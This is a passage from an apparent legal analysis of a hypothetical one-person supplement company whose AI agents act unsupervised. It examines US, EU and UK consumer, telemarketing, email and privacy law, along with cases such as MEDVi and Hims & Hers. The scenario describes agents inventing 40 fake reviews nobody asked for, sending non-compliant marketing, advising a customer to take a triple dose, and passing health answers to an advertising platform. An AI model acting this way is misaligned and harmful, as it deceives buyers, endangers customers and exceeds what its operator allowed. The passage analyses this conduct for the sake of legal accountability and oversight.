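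Anyone who received one of the calls can sue for $500, or for their actual loss if it is greater, without proving that the company was careless. A judge can triple the $500 if the company acted "willfully or knowingly". Courts disagree about whether that means knowing that the calls were going out or knowing that the people called had not agreed to them. Dana knew neither, so her company has a fair chance of owing only the lower amount. For 200 calls, the total would range from $100,000 to $300,000.

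The TCPA separately protects numbers on the national do-not-call registry. Someone who receives more than one unlawful marketing call within 12 months can sue for up to $500 a call, and a court can triple that amount here too, but a company has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent such calls. Judges are split over whether this part of the statute covers text messages (Orrick, *Court allows putative class action to proceed*, 2026; the newsletter *TCPA Tracker*, 2026). A federal court in Illinois held that it does and let a woman sue a car dealership, while one in Florida held that a text message is not a telephone call and dismissed the claim. The legal risk of using a texting agent instead of a calling agent therefore differs between states.

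### State law

Every state bans deceptive trade practices, and most of these laws, unlike Section 5, let customers sue. Some also set a minimum award or multiply the customer's loss. Someone who bought the supplement because of the invented reviews might recover its price under such a law, and a law firm might sue on behalf of all the buyers.

State email laws have produced much larger claims. CAN-SPAM overrides most of them but allows laws against falsity and deception in email. California's section 17529.5 bans commercial emails with false sender information or misleading subject lines. Snell & Wilmer's *California's Anti-Spam Statute Has Vast Potential Consequences for Businesses* gives the damages as up to $1,000 per email and $1 million per incident. According to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, a court can reduce these limits to $100 per email and $100,000 per incident if the company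 had reasonable safeguards against unlawful emails.

Crowell & Moring's *Report as Spam* (2025) describes a wave of suits in which plaintiffs argue that a company is liable under this law even if it neither intended the violation nor sent the email. A California appeal court accepted much of that argument in *Hypertouch v. ValueClick* (2011), holding that the law covers companies that advertise in deceptive emails, not only those that send them. Dana's emails would break the California law if her agent made up a subject line such as "Your order has shipped", but the missing opt-out doesn't break it by itself because it is not a falsehood.

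Washington's email law lets recipients claim $500 for a misleading subject line. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) knew of no plaintiff in the recent Washington cases who claimed to have read the emails, yet plaintiffs often seek more than a billion dollars per case. Many of the suits allege that the retailer always has a sale on, so an email announcing a sale is misleading. An agent that tests hundreds of subject lines to see which ones sell could easily arrive at similar wording.

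The table sets out what the main American rules could cost Dana's company, if every recipient was in the United States.

| Act | Who can sue | Maximum per violation | Theoretical total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 fake reviews (FTC review rule) | FTC | $53,088 | $2,123,520 |
| 10,000 emails (CAN-SPAM) | FTC | $53,088 | $530,880,000 |
| 10,000 emails (CAN-SPAM) | State attorneys general | $250 | $2 million in any one state, before tripling |
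| 200 calls (TCPA) | Each person called | $500, or $1,500 if willful or knowing | $100,000 to $300,000 |
| Advice to take a triple dose (Section 5) | FTC | No penalty for a first breach | $0, plus an order |

The customer in hospital gets nothing from any of these rules, and would have to sue for negligence or under a state consumer law.

### What companies have paid

No small business has paid anything close to $530 million for emails that violate CAN-SPAM. In 2024 the security-camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million over more than 30 million marketing emails, or less than ten cents an email. That was then the FTC's largest CAN-SPAM penalty. A year earlier, Experian's consumer business agreed to pay $650,000 over marketing emails that gave customers no way to opt out.

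Cure Encapsulations is a closer match for Dana's company. It sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon, and the FTC alleged in 2019 that its owner had paid a website for fake reviews. The settlement included a $12.8 million judgment, which the FTC agreed to suspend if the owner paid $50,000 and some overdue taxes. Payments are larger when the conduct is more serious and the company has money. According to the FTC, the addiction-treatment company Evoke Wellness and its officers agreed in June 2025 to pay a $1.9 million civil penalty after allegedly using deceptive search advertisements and telemarketing to pass themselves off as other clinics.

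Settlements are low partly because the statute requires courts to consider how much the company was at fault, its past violations, its ability to pay and whether a penalty would put it out of business. The FTC also settles with companies that have already spent the money.

Courts have less room for leniency in private claims. A judge who finds that a synthetic-voice call violated the TCPA must award at least $500 for it. A jury found that the weight-loss company ViSalus had placed more than 1.8 million unlawful prerecorded calls, and the minimum award came to $925 million. In 2022 a federal appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether an award that large violated due process. Dana's $100,000 is far too small for that argument. Although the calls have one of the smallest totals in the table, they are the violation most likely to cost her a significant amount, because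 each of the 200 recipients can sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each member state has written into national law, bans traders from misleading consumers in ways that could affect their decisions. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, so the authority doesn't have to show any effect on consumers. Since 2022 the list has included submitting false consumer reviews, or commissioning someone else to submit them, to promote a product. The 40 reviews fit that description.

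The directive is also stricter than American law about a single wrong answer. The cable company UPC told a Hungarian customer the wrong dates for a billing period, and he paid for longer than he should have. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that this could be a misleading practice even though the error was unintentional, affected only one person and concerned something he could have checked himself. If the customer whom Dana's support agent misinformed about a dose lives in the EU, the company could hardly defend the answer as an isolated mistake.

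National consumer authorities enforce the directive. When several authorities jointly pursue a serious cross-border case, member states must set the maximum fine at no less than 4 per cent of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned. Consumers also have remedies, such as compensation, a price reduction or the right to end the contract.

The rules on emails and calls are also stricter in Europe than in the United States. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a company generally needs consent before it sends marketing emails to individuals, unless it is offering similar products to existing customers. Automated marketing calls also need consent. A working opt-out would not have made the emails that Dana's agent sent to strangers in Europe legal. The UK has equivalent rules, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine for breaking them from £500,000 to £17.5 million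 or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The UK replaced its version of the unfair-practices rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The act bans fake reviews outright and, since April 2025, has let the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer regulator, fine companies without going to court. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a one-person company with sales of £400,000 could be fined up to £300,000. According to Ashurst's *Free agent*, the CMA's power to fine applies whether a human or an AI makes the misleading claim.

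The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on March 9, 2026, tells a business that it is responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. This is consistent with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool. The taskforce was discussing claims for harm between private parties, whereas consumer law puts the duty directly on the trader. The CMA therefore doesn't need vicarious liability, and uses the comparison with an employee only to explain the result to businesses.

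The guidance asks businesses to do four things:

- tell customers that they are dealing with an AI agent if that might affect their decisions
- train and test the agent for compliance with consumer law, or check that the supplier has done so
- monitor it, with a human checking its decisions
- fix problems quickly, especially if the agent reaches many people or vulnerable ones

In its marketing campaign example, which is close to Dana's case, someone "with appropriate experience" should regularly review what the agent produces, especially any public statements. For customer service, the CMA wants someone to review how the agent answers different questions and correct its prompts if it keeps getting a product's features wrong.

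RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance is not legally binding but indicates what the CMA will expect when it uses its powers. Meeting that expectation is awkward for a one-person firm, because the appeal of the business is that nobody has to read the agents' output. The only person who could read it is Dana, who may know nothing about supplements or consumer law. She does not have to approve every message, but she does need to read a sample regularly, and a glance at her product page would have revealed the reviews. The guidance does not address whether a firm that did all this and still published a false review would escape a fine, and it states more than once that the business remains responsible for whatever the agent does.

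### MEDVi

MEDVi has become the standard example of a tiny company that used AI to grow very fast. It markets erectile dysfunction pills and compounded weight-loss drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) gives the fullest account. The company has two full-time employees, founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother Elliot, and also uses contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. Gallagher told the *Times* that he built it with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Midjourney and Runway. CareValidate and OpenLoop Health supply the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance.

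EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* puts MEDVi's 2025 revenue at $401 million. The *Times* projected $1.8 billion for 2026 and said it had seen the company's accounts.

On February 20, 2026, six weeks before the *Times* article, the FDA sent MEDVi, LLC a warning letter about its marketing. The FDA objected to claims such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®", which in its view falsely implied that the agency had approved or evaluated the products. It also objected that the website made MEDVi look like the maker of the drugs. In a warning letter, the FDA states its view that a company has broken the law and threatens seizure or an injunction, but the letter is not a court's finding.

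On April 3, the journalist Buntz searched Meta's advertising library for "medvi" and found more than 5,000 active advertisements, many from the pages of apparently invented physicians. One of them, "Dr. Robert Whitworth", had an address in Montana that does not seem to exist, and his page was listed as an entertainment website. Others were named "Professor Albust Dongledore" and "Dr. Richard Hörzgock". Several personas shared the same script. Business Insider traced one doctor's profile to a phone number in Angola and another to a clothing shop in the Republic of Congo. The year before, Futurism had reported that the company's website showed AI-altered before-and-after photographs of patients, and Gallagher later admitted to the *Times* that the first version of the site had used them.

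In the letter *Weight Loss Advertisements* (2025), state attorneys general complained to Meta that misleading promotions for weight-loss products, many of them AI-generated, were flooding its platforms. Moneywise reports that the National Consumers League and other groups asked the FTC in September 2025 to investigate MEDVi and five other telehealth companies.

MEDVi blamed its affiliates. In a statement on April 8, Gallagher said that the website in the FDA's letter, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate marketing agency, that his company had "never received a letter from the FDA", and that it had only recently learned of advertisements with possibly AI-generated doctors. Harrison Dupré identified several problems with this account in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*. When Futurism first looked at medvi.io, the site had no affiliate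 notice and listed a medvi.org email address for inquiries. At the time of the violations in the FDA's letter, MEDVi's own homepage at medvi.org showed the same AI-generated bottles. MEDVi did not answer when Futurism asked who the affiliate was and when it took over the site. Gallagher had also publicly defended the pictures of doctors on April 3, comparing them to stock photographs.

Blaming affiliates would be a weak legal defence for MEDVi, even if they placed all the advertisements. In a case about weight-loss products and emails without a working opt-out, the FTC warned marketers that "affiliate arrangements won't insulate wrongdoers from liability". In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court held a company that ran an affiliate network liable for its affiliates' fake news sites because it knew about the deception and had the power to control it. Gallagher told Business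 Insider that "maybe 30%" of MEDVi's advertising went through affiliates and that the company worked to take down advertisements with undisclosed AI doctors. After the reporters' questions, the number of active advertisements fell from more than 5,000 to about 2,800. If MEDVi caused that drop, it had the kind of control that counted against LeadClick. After Futurism's report in May 2025, it would also struggle to claim that it didn't know about fake images in general.

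*The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) describes lawsuits against MEDVi as of April 7. Jona Siuksta sued in Florida in May 2025 over marketing texts allegedly sent to a number on the do-not-call registry. MEDVi never responded, and he withdrew the case without asking for a default judgment, which makes Keeler suspect a settlement. Kymberly Starling brought a similar claim in California over texts that she says an unidentified contractor sent for MEDVi. MEDVi admitted that it markets semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, but denied sending unlawful texts or knowing who the contractor was. Starling's case was still open.

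*James v. Medvi LLC*, filed in federal court in California on March 20, 2026, involves the largest sum. Dallas James alleges that MEDVi pays affiliates who send spam with false sender details. The email he cites came from a nonsense address, gave the company's location as "123 Wellness Blvd, Healthtown, USA", and used unusual characters in the subject line that could get past spam filters. He claims $1,000 per email under California's section 17529.5 for a class of at least 100,000 people, or at least $100 million if each received one email.

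The ceiling of $1 million per incident makes that figure much less certain. California law defines an incident as a single transmission of substantially similar emails, to one person or many. If one mailing went to all 100,000 people, the class could win at most $1 million. To reach $100 million, James would need to show at least 100 separate mailings, each large enough to hit the ceiling. If MEDVi could prove it had reasonable safeguards, the ceiling would be $100,000 per mailing, but the "Healthtown" address suggests that nobody was checking.

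A contract dispute gives some evidence of how the affiliates worked. The Offer, a marketing company, sued MEDVi in Los Angeles in December 2025 over two unpaid invoices totaling $1,061,535. It says it brought MEDVi "tens of millions of dollars" in monthly revenue for a fee per customer, and that MEDVi had to run tracking code on its pages to count those customers. A merchant with that kind of tracking can usually see which partner sent each buyer. Keeler thinks the spam and the invoices probably come from the same operation. But the filings he quotes describe online personalities and paid advertising, and don't show that The Offer sent any spam. In March 2026 the judge allowed The Offer to secure the debt against the assets of MEDVi and of Gallagher, who had personally guaranteed it.

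In another case, Darby Day alleges that OpenLoop and a pharmacy sold tirzepatide tablets with no proven effect. He bought the tablets through MEDVi but did not sue it. Law360's *Jeff S. Westerman (Burbank, CA)* lists a further suit, *J.F. v. Medvi LLC*, filed on April 21, 2026. No ruling in these cases up to early April found that MEDVi had broken advertising, email or telephone law.

It can be hard to establish who sent an advertisement, as a lawsuit against another company with a similar name shows. In *Wilson v. Medvidi*, a man sued MEDvidi, which prescribes ADHD medication, over texts advertising weight-loss drugs. In January the judge refused to dismiss the case, because the plaintiff alleged that the texts named MEDvidi's platform and linked to its website (TCPAWorld, 2026). Keeler checked the links in the plaintiff's exhibits and found that they led to medvi.org or a bulk-texting service,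 or no longer worked. If he is right, MEDvidi has been paying lawyers to defend it in a case about another company's marketing.

MEDVi is an imperfect model for Dana's business. Its known uses of AI are making images, text and software, and no published evidence shows an agent deciding on its own to invent a doctor. MEDVi's example still shows how quickly a two-person company can publish more advertising than it can check, and that blaming affiliates works no better than blaming agents.

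### What the FTC has punished in its AI cases

The FTC announced a group of five AI cases, Operation AI Comply, in September 2024 and has brought others before and since. The table sorts the main ones by the conduct the agency objected to.

| Conduct | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating what an AI product can do | DoNotPay | $193,000 and a notice to subscribers |
| Overstating what an AI product can do | accessiBe | $1 million |
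| Promising income from AI-run online shops | Ascend | $25 million judgment, partly suspended, and a ban on selling business opportunities |
| Using an AI system that harmed customers | Rite Aid | Five-year ban on facial recognition |
| Fake testimonials and hidden fees | NextMed | $150,000 |

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, and the FTC finalized the order in February 2025. Because the case was about advertising, no client had to show that the chatbot had drafted a bad contract. accessiBe claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards for disabled users.

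Ascend told customers that its AI tools would help them earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops. The FTC alleged that customers lost at least $25 million. FBA Machine made similar promises, as did Air AI, which the FTC sued in 2025 over claims including that its AI agents could replace sales staff. AI was part of the sales pitch in these cases, but a seller making the same promises about a secret trading method would have broken the same law.

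Only one of the five cases in the FTC's Operation AI Comply was about what an AI tool produced. That case was against Rytr, a writing service that could generate reviews, and the FTC withdrew its order against the company in December 2025.

The AI cases mostly concern false claims about AI, and they give little guidance on acts that an agent carries out. Nearly all ended in settlements, which bind the companies that signed them. Other companies' lawyers read settlements for clues about the FTC's thinking, but judges don't have to follow them. Dana could truthfully say that DoNotPay and Ascend have little to do with her, because she has made no claims about AI and her customers may not know that she uses it.

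The FTC alleged in 2023 that Rite Aid's facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that staff then followed, searched or accused them. The agency called the conduct unfair because the pharmacy chain had failed to test the system's accuracy, train the staff who used it or monitor its mistakes. It did not accuse Rite Aid of lying about the system. Much the same complaint could apply to a business that lets an AI support agent advise customers on doses without testing or monitoring it. The regulator would have to show substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid, which would be easier for a stay in hospital than for a fake review.

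NextMed is the better guide on reviews. The FTC describes it as a telehealth platform that connected customers to prescribers of weight-loss drugs. According to Foley's *Health Care Marketing Enforcement*, its operators agreed on July 14, 2025 to settle charges of false pricing, misleading weight-loss claims and fake testimonials. Advertisements offered membership at "only $79 for your first month" without disclosing what the drugs would cost. Inside Privacy's *FTC Targets Weight Loss Membership Program* explains that the agency relied on Sections 5 and 12, the ordinary advertising provisions. According to the FTC, the order bars the operators from manipulating reviews, for instance by paying customers to remove bad ones. *The FTC Takes a Shot at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* (2025) reports that the order also makes the company and its principals responsible for paying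 $150,000.

None of the charges depended on who or what had written the testimonials. The FTC had treated automated deception the same way in 2014, when it accused JDI Dating, which ran dating websites, of using computer-generated profiles to send members messages that seemed to come from real people nearby. The company agreed to pay $616,165. Nobody at JDI had typed each message, but the company had set up the software that sent them. Dana had also set up her software, but she never asked for the reviews. That difference would matter only when the FTC sought a penalty.

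## Privacy violations

A privacy violation can happen without the customer noticing, as when Dana's data agent sent 3,000 customers' health answers to an advertising platform. Under European law, responsibility depends on the role each party played. American law has no equivalent general rule, and liability depends largely on the company's size, where its customers live and what it promised them.

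### Controller and processor

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers foreign companies that sell to people in the EU, and the UK has kept its own version, so Dana's company has to comply with both. The *controller* is whoever decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles the data for the controller and may use it only as the controller instructs. A shop that hires a payroll company is the controller of its staff's bank details, and the payroll company is a processor.

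Whether a company is a controller or a processor depends on what it actually does, so it doesn't become a processor just because a contract calls it one. *Transparenz- und Erklärbarkeitsanforderungen der KI-Verordnung und der Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2026), a research paper from Fachbereich Europa, the German parliament's Europe unit, describes this as a functional test of who sets the "why" and the "how". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, allows a processor to choose technical details such as the software. Only the controller may decide the essentials, which include what data to use, how long to keep them and who receives them.

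Choosing to send the data to the advertising platform was therefore a controller's decision, and no human at Dana's company made it. Her company could argue that it cannot have decided on a transfer it didn't know about.

The Spanish and UK data-protection authorities hold a business responsible for how its AI agents use personal data. Under the Spanish authority's guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026), the controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, whether or not those means include AI agents. The guide adds that a controller plays a part in what an agent does with data, if only by choosing to use one. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* says technical autonomy does not change who is responsible under the GDPR. In the UK, the Information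 Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in *Data protection and privacy risks* that an organisation is still responsible for how it uses personal data even if it blames its agent for a mistake.

Dana had also made the decisions that led to the transfer. She collected the answers, connected the agent to both the customer database and the advertising account, and told it to sell more. Her role was more direct than the one the EU's Court of Justice required of the Jehovah's Witnesses community in a 2018 case. The court held that the community could be a controller, jointly with its members, of notes they took on doorstep visits, even if it hadn't seen the notes or given written instructions about them.

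Dana's company would be in a better position if it had hired an outside data firm. A processor that starts deciding for itself what the data is used for becomes a controller for that use, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that an authority cannot fine the original controller for processing to which it could not reasonably have agreed. Software cannot become a controller, so the responsibility stays with Dana's company. Using an agent instead of a human can weaken a customer's negligence claim, but here it removes an excuse the company might otherwise have had.

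The advertising platform has duties too. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a German clothing shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and transmitting visitors' data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. Dana's company and the platform probably share responsibility in a similar way, and the platform is a controller in its own right if it uses the answers for its own purposes.

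### When the model provider is a controller

All five of Dana's agents send text to the model provider, which receives personal data whenever that text includes a customer's name or health answers. The AEPD treats an outside service that receives personal data from an agent as a processor. If an agent only requests something like an exchange rate from a service, and nothing links the request to a person, the service has no role under data-protection law.

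The GDPR requires a contract between controller and processor. Telekom Deutschland's *Ergänzende Bedingungen Auftragsverarbeitung (ErgB-AV) für Business GPT* (2026), the terms for a German business chatbot, name the customer as controller and Telekom as processor. A sole owner can rarely negotiate such terms but still has to check that the provider offers them.

The provider becomes a controller when it uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its models. It then needs a legal basis for that use, and the operator needs one for sharing the data. Providers usually promise not to train on data from paid business services without permission, but the terms for consumer chatbot accounts often allow it unless the user opts out. An owner who pastes the questionnaire answers into a personal account may have supplied training data without meaning to.

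Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, published its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* on December 4, 2026. Several companies, which the statement does not name, have already dropped plans to train models on private messages that their agents could reach, after the Commission intervened. The Commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because the people on the other end of the messages are unlikely to know that an agent is involved. It told the companies that they may train on health data only if they comply fully with the GDPR.

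A developer who publishes a free framework and never receives the data is neither a controller nor a processor, so the duty to keep the data secure falls on the operator, and it can be a heavy one. The Dutch authority warned in February 2026 against using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and similar systems, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers*. Users give such an agent full access to their computer, including email and files, and the authority saw major risks of data breaches and account takeovers.

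Platforms that run the agents are harder to classify. Under the Spanish guide, a company that supplies the whole agent as a service is a processor and its customer is the controller. But if a platform like Polsia decides which companies receive the data, and its customer has never seen the agents' instructions, the platform is deciding essential parts of the processing and may well be a controller too. *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* lists the difficulty of working out these roles among the new risks of AI agents.

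### Duties of a one-person firm

Health data are a protected category, which a company may use only under a specific exception. For a supplement seller, that exception is usually the customer's explicit consent. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that the details people enter when ordering non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, and answers about a customer's sleep are a clearer case. Dana's customers filled in a questionnaire on a supplement website, and unless they also agreed to the use of their answers for advertising, the transfer was unlawful regardless of which advertising platform received them.

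Most of the GDPR's duties apply to a firm of any size.

| Duty | Exemption for small firms | Dana's company |
|---|---|---|
| Have a legal ground, and explicit consent for health data | None | In breach, unless customers agreed to the transfer |
| Tell customers who receives their data | None | In breach if its privacy notice left out the platform |
| Keep records of how it uses data | Firms with fewer than 250 staff, unless the use is regular, risky or involves health data | Must keep records |
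| Assess the risks before high-risk processing | None | Probably needed an assessment |
| Report a data breach to the authority within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | None | Probably must report the transfer |
| Appoint a data-protection officer | Depends on the scale and type of processing, not the number of staff | Probably exempt with 3,000 customers |
| Appoint a representative in the EU and another in the UK | Foreign firms whose processing is only occasional and low-risk | Must appoint both |

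The exemption from record-keeping doesn't cover regular use of personal data, and any business that keeps a customer list uses such data regularly. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the exemption's limit to 750 staff and requiring records only for high-risk processing. That would exempt many small shops, but probably not one that shares customers' answers to health questions with advertisers.

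The ICO warns that companies may define an agent's purpose too broadly, to cover anything the agent might do. "Double sales" is an example, because almost any use of customer data could serve it. The ICO also says organisations should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. Dana's data agent may have needed order histories, but it did not need the questionnaire.

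Under the Rule of 2 in the Spanish guide, an agent should have further safeguards if it can take in material from outsiders that might contain an attack, reach sensitive data, and act on its own. Dana's agent could do all three if the questionnaire let customers write free text. The AEPD also recommends a list of permitted services and human approval for the riskiest actions. Dana could have done both in an afternoon by blocking transfers to any company not on a short list and requiring her approval before health data left the database.

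British guidance is still incomplete. The ICO's January 2026 report on agents sets out early thinking, not formal guidance (Inside Privacy, *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI & Data Protection*). In May, the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents and an AI code of practice during 2026/27. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO also plans to help small firms check off-the-shelf AI tools before they buy them. The code was still in preparation in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), which advises companies to review their use of AI now.

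### Fines in Europe

The maximum fine under the GDPR for the most serious breaches, including the unlawful use of health data, is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for other breaches, such as failing to keep records, is €10 million or 2 per cent. The UK limits are £17.5 million or 4 per cent, and £8.7 million or 2 per cent.

An authority can fine a company only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the authority does not have to show that managers knew about the breach. Dana's ignorance is therefore no defence, and connecting an unsupervised agent to both health data and an advertising account looks negligent.

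Fines have to be proportionate, and the EDPB's method for calculating them produces much smaller figures for small companies. The calculation for a serious breach starts at between 20 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum. If the company's turnover is €2 million or less, the authority may then use only 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of that figure. For Dana's company, the result would be between €8,000 and €80,000, which the authority could raise or lower depending on how she behaved.

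Larger companies have paid more for similar transfers. In 2024 the Swedish authority fined the pharmacy chain Apoteket 37 million kronor and its online competitor Apohem 8 million kronor for sending customers' data to Meta through a tracking pixel, a piece of code on a website that reports what visitors do. It fined the bank Avanza 15 million kronor for a transfer that began when the bank switched on two of Meta's functions by mistake. None of these cases involved an AI agent, but Dana's company would be very unlikely to persuade the same authority that an unintended transfer deserves no penalty.

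Customers can also claim compensation, including for distress, if they can prove that the breach harmed them. The Court of Justice held in *juris* (2024) that a company cannot avoid paying merely by showing that a person acting under its authority ignored its instructions. A business owner would have an even weaker defence if the AI agent had no relevant instructions to ignore.

European fines are hard to collect from an American company with no assets in Europe. Clearview AI, a US facial-recognition company, left fines from several European authorities unpaid for years.

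### American thresholds

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't cover a company that only sells supplements. Many state privacy laws exempt small companies, but they measure size in different ways.

The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to a company that does business in the state and meets at least one of three conditions: it has annual revenue above $26,625,000; it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 Californian consumers or households a year; or it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The state adjusts the revenue figure for inflation every two years, next in January 2027.

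Dana's company falls below all three thresholds, assuming its revenue is less than $26.6 million. The number of employees doesn't matter. MEDVi has a staff of two and is far above the revenue threshold. A small firm can also reach the second threshold by accident. If its website has a tracking pixel that shares visitors' details with an advertising platform, about 274 new Californian visitors a day are enough to reach 100,000 in a year.

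Other states have narrower exemptions or none, especially for health data.

| State law | Which firms it covers | What it means for Dana's company |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Any size | Needs consent to share health data beyond what the customer's request requires, and a signed authorisation to sell them |
| Connecticut, Data Privacy Act as amended from July 2026 | Any firm that handles sensitive data, apart from payment data | Needs consent to use health data |
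| Texas and Nebraska privacy acts | Small businesses exempt, except from one rule | Needs consent before selling sensitive data |

In Texas, as in California, selling personal data includes exchanging it for anything of value, not just cash. When California sued the cosmetics chain Sephora, the state treated giving customer data to outside companies in return for advertising and analytics as a sale. Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle in 2022. Dana's company paid the platform and received no money for the answers, but it may have received better-targeted advertisements in return. A Texas prosecutor could seek up to $7,500 per violation if the company failed to fix the violation within 30 days of a warning.

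Of these states, Washington poses the greatest legal risk to a small firm because its residents can sue under the state's consumer-protection law. They must show an injury to their business or property, which is harder than showing that a company shared their answers. A customer might argue that she would not have bought the supplement, or would have paid less, if she had known her answers would be shared.

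### Hims & Hers

Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to companies of any size, and the FTC treats a broken privacy promise as deception. The FTC case closest to Dana's was filed on July 29, 2026 against Hims & Hers, a large telehealth company that sells weight-loss drugs and treatments for hair loss, erectile dysfunction and mental health. According to *US FTC sues Hims & Hers for sending user health info* (Godoy, 2026), the agency alleges that the company shared users' health information with advertising companies, including Meta and Snap, after leading users to believe it was private. Los Angeles County and the state of Utah joined the suit.

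The FTC also alleges that most customers are charged for a prescription soon after they fill in an intake form, without ever consulting a provider, and that the company makes it hard to cancel. Hims & Hers called the claims baseless and accused the agency of trying "to generate headlines at our expense". Hughes (2026) notes in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* that the regulators regard the sharing of health data as illegal, but a complaint contains only allegations.

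If Dana's website promised to keep the answers private, the FTC could make the same argument against her company, whether or not she knew about the transfer. If the site promised nothing, the agency would have to argue that the transfer was unfair, as it did against BetterHelp, an online therapy company that agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million. BetterHelp had asked new customers about their mental health in a questionnaire and then shared information about them with Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies. According to the complaint, it let a junior analyst, a recent graduate who had never worked in marketing, decide which customers' information to upload to Facebook. The FTC's objection to giving an inexperienced employee too much freedom and too little supervision would apply just as well to Dana's data agent.

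The FTC cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first breach of Section 5, but public prosecutors in California can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair-competition law, which applies to businesses of any size. If 300 of Dana's 3,000 customers live in California and a judge counts each as one violation, the maximum penalty is $750,000.

The FTC once had another way to seek penalties. In 2023 it argued that GoodRx, a prescription-discount company, should have reported its sharing of data with advertisers as a breach under a federal rule on health records. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. According to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*, the agency has rescinded a Biden-era policy requiring health apps and devices to warn users of breaches. The change probably matters little to Dana, because a single shop's questionnaire is unlikely to count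 as a health record under the health-records rule.

### Wiretap claims against AI vendors

Private plaintiffs have turned to the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which lawmakers wrote to stop telephone wiretapping. It bans outsiders from reading or listening to a communication in transit without the consent of everyone involved, and also bans secretly recording confidential conversations. A victim can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. The law applies to businesses of any size and covers anyone who helps the eavesdropper, so a customer can sue both the AI vendor and the business that uses the vendor's product.

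A party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so the main dispute is whether a vendor counts as part of the business. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a vendor recorded visits to a diet app's website. A federal judge in California compared the vendor to a tape recorder held by the app's owner and dismissed the claim. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked whether the vendor was capable of using the recordings for its own purposes. If it was, it counted as an outsider, even if it had never done so.

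Judges have since applied the capability test to AI vendors. In *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025), callers to companies including Verizon alleged that Google's customer-service AI had listened to and transcribed their calls. Google's terms barred it from training models on the calls without its business customer's permission. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google was still capable of using the data even though it needed permission. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (August 2025), a woman sued ConverseNow, whose AI voice assistant had taken her Domino's pizza order. Judge Susan Illston let the case continue because the plaintiff alleged that ConverseNow used callers' data to improve its own products. Neither ruling found that the vendor had broken the law.

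Other decisions favour the vendors and the businesses that use them. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (July 2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over a shoe company's website chat because the plaintiff had no evidence that the software supplier, Salesforce, had read her messages in transit. The decision sets no precedent, and a model provider would find it harder to argue that it had not read messages in transit, since a model has to process a message's content to answer it. In October 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for an eating-disorder clinic that had used Meta's pixel, because Meta had not read the data in transit. He called the statute "a total mess" and urged the legislature to rewrite it. The California Senate had voted in June 2025 to exempt ordinary commercial uses, but the Assembly did not pass the bill that year.

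A wiretap claim over the health answers would be weak against Dana's company or the platform, because her agent copied the answers out of a database and nobody intercepted them in transit. A tracking pixel on the questionnaire page would have created more legal risk, since it could have sent each answer to the platform as the customer typed. In August 2025 a San Francisco jury found Meta liable under the same California act for collecting health data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app.

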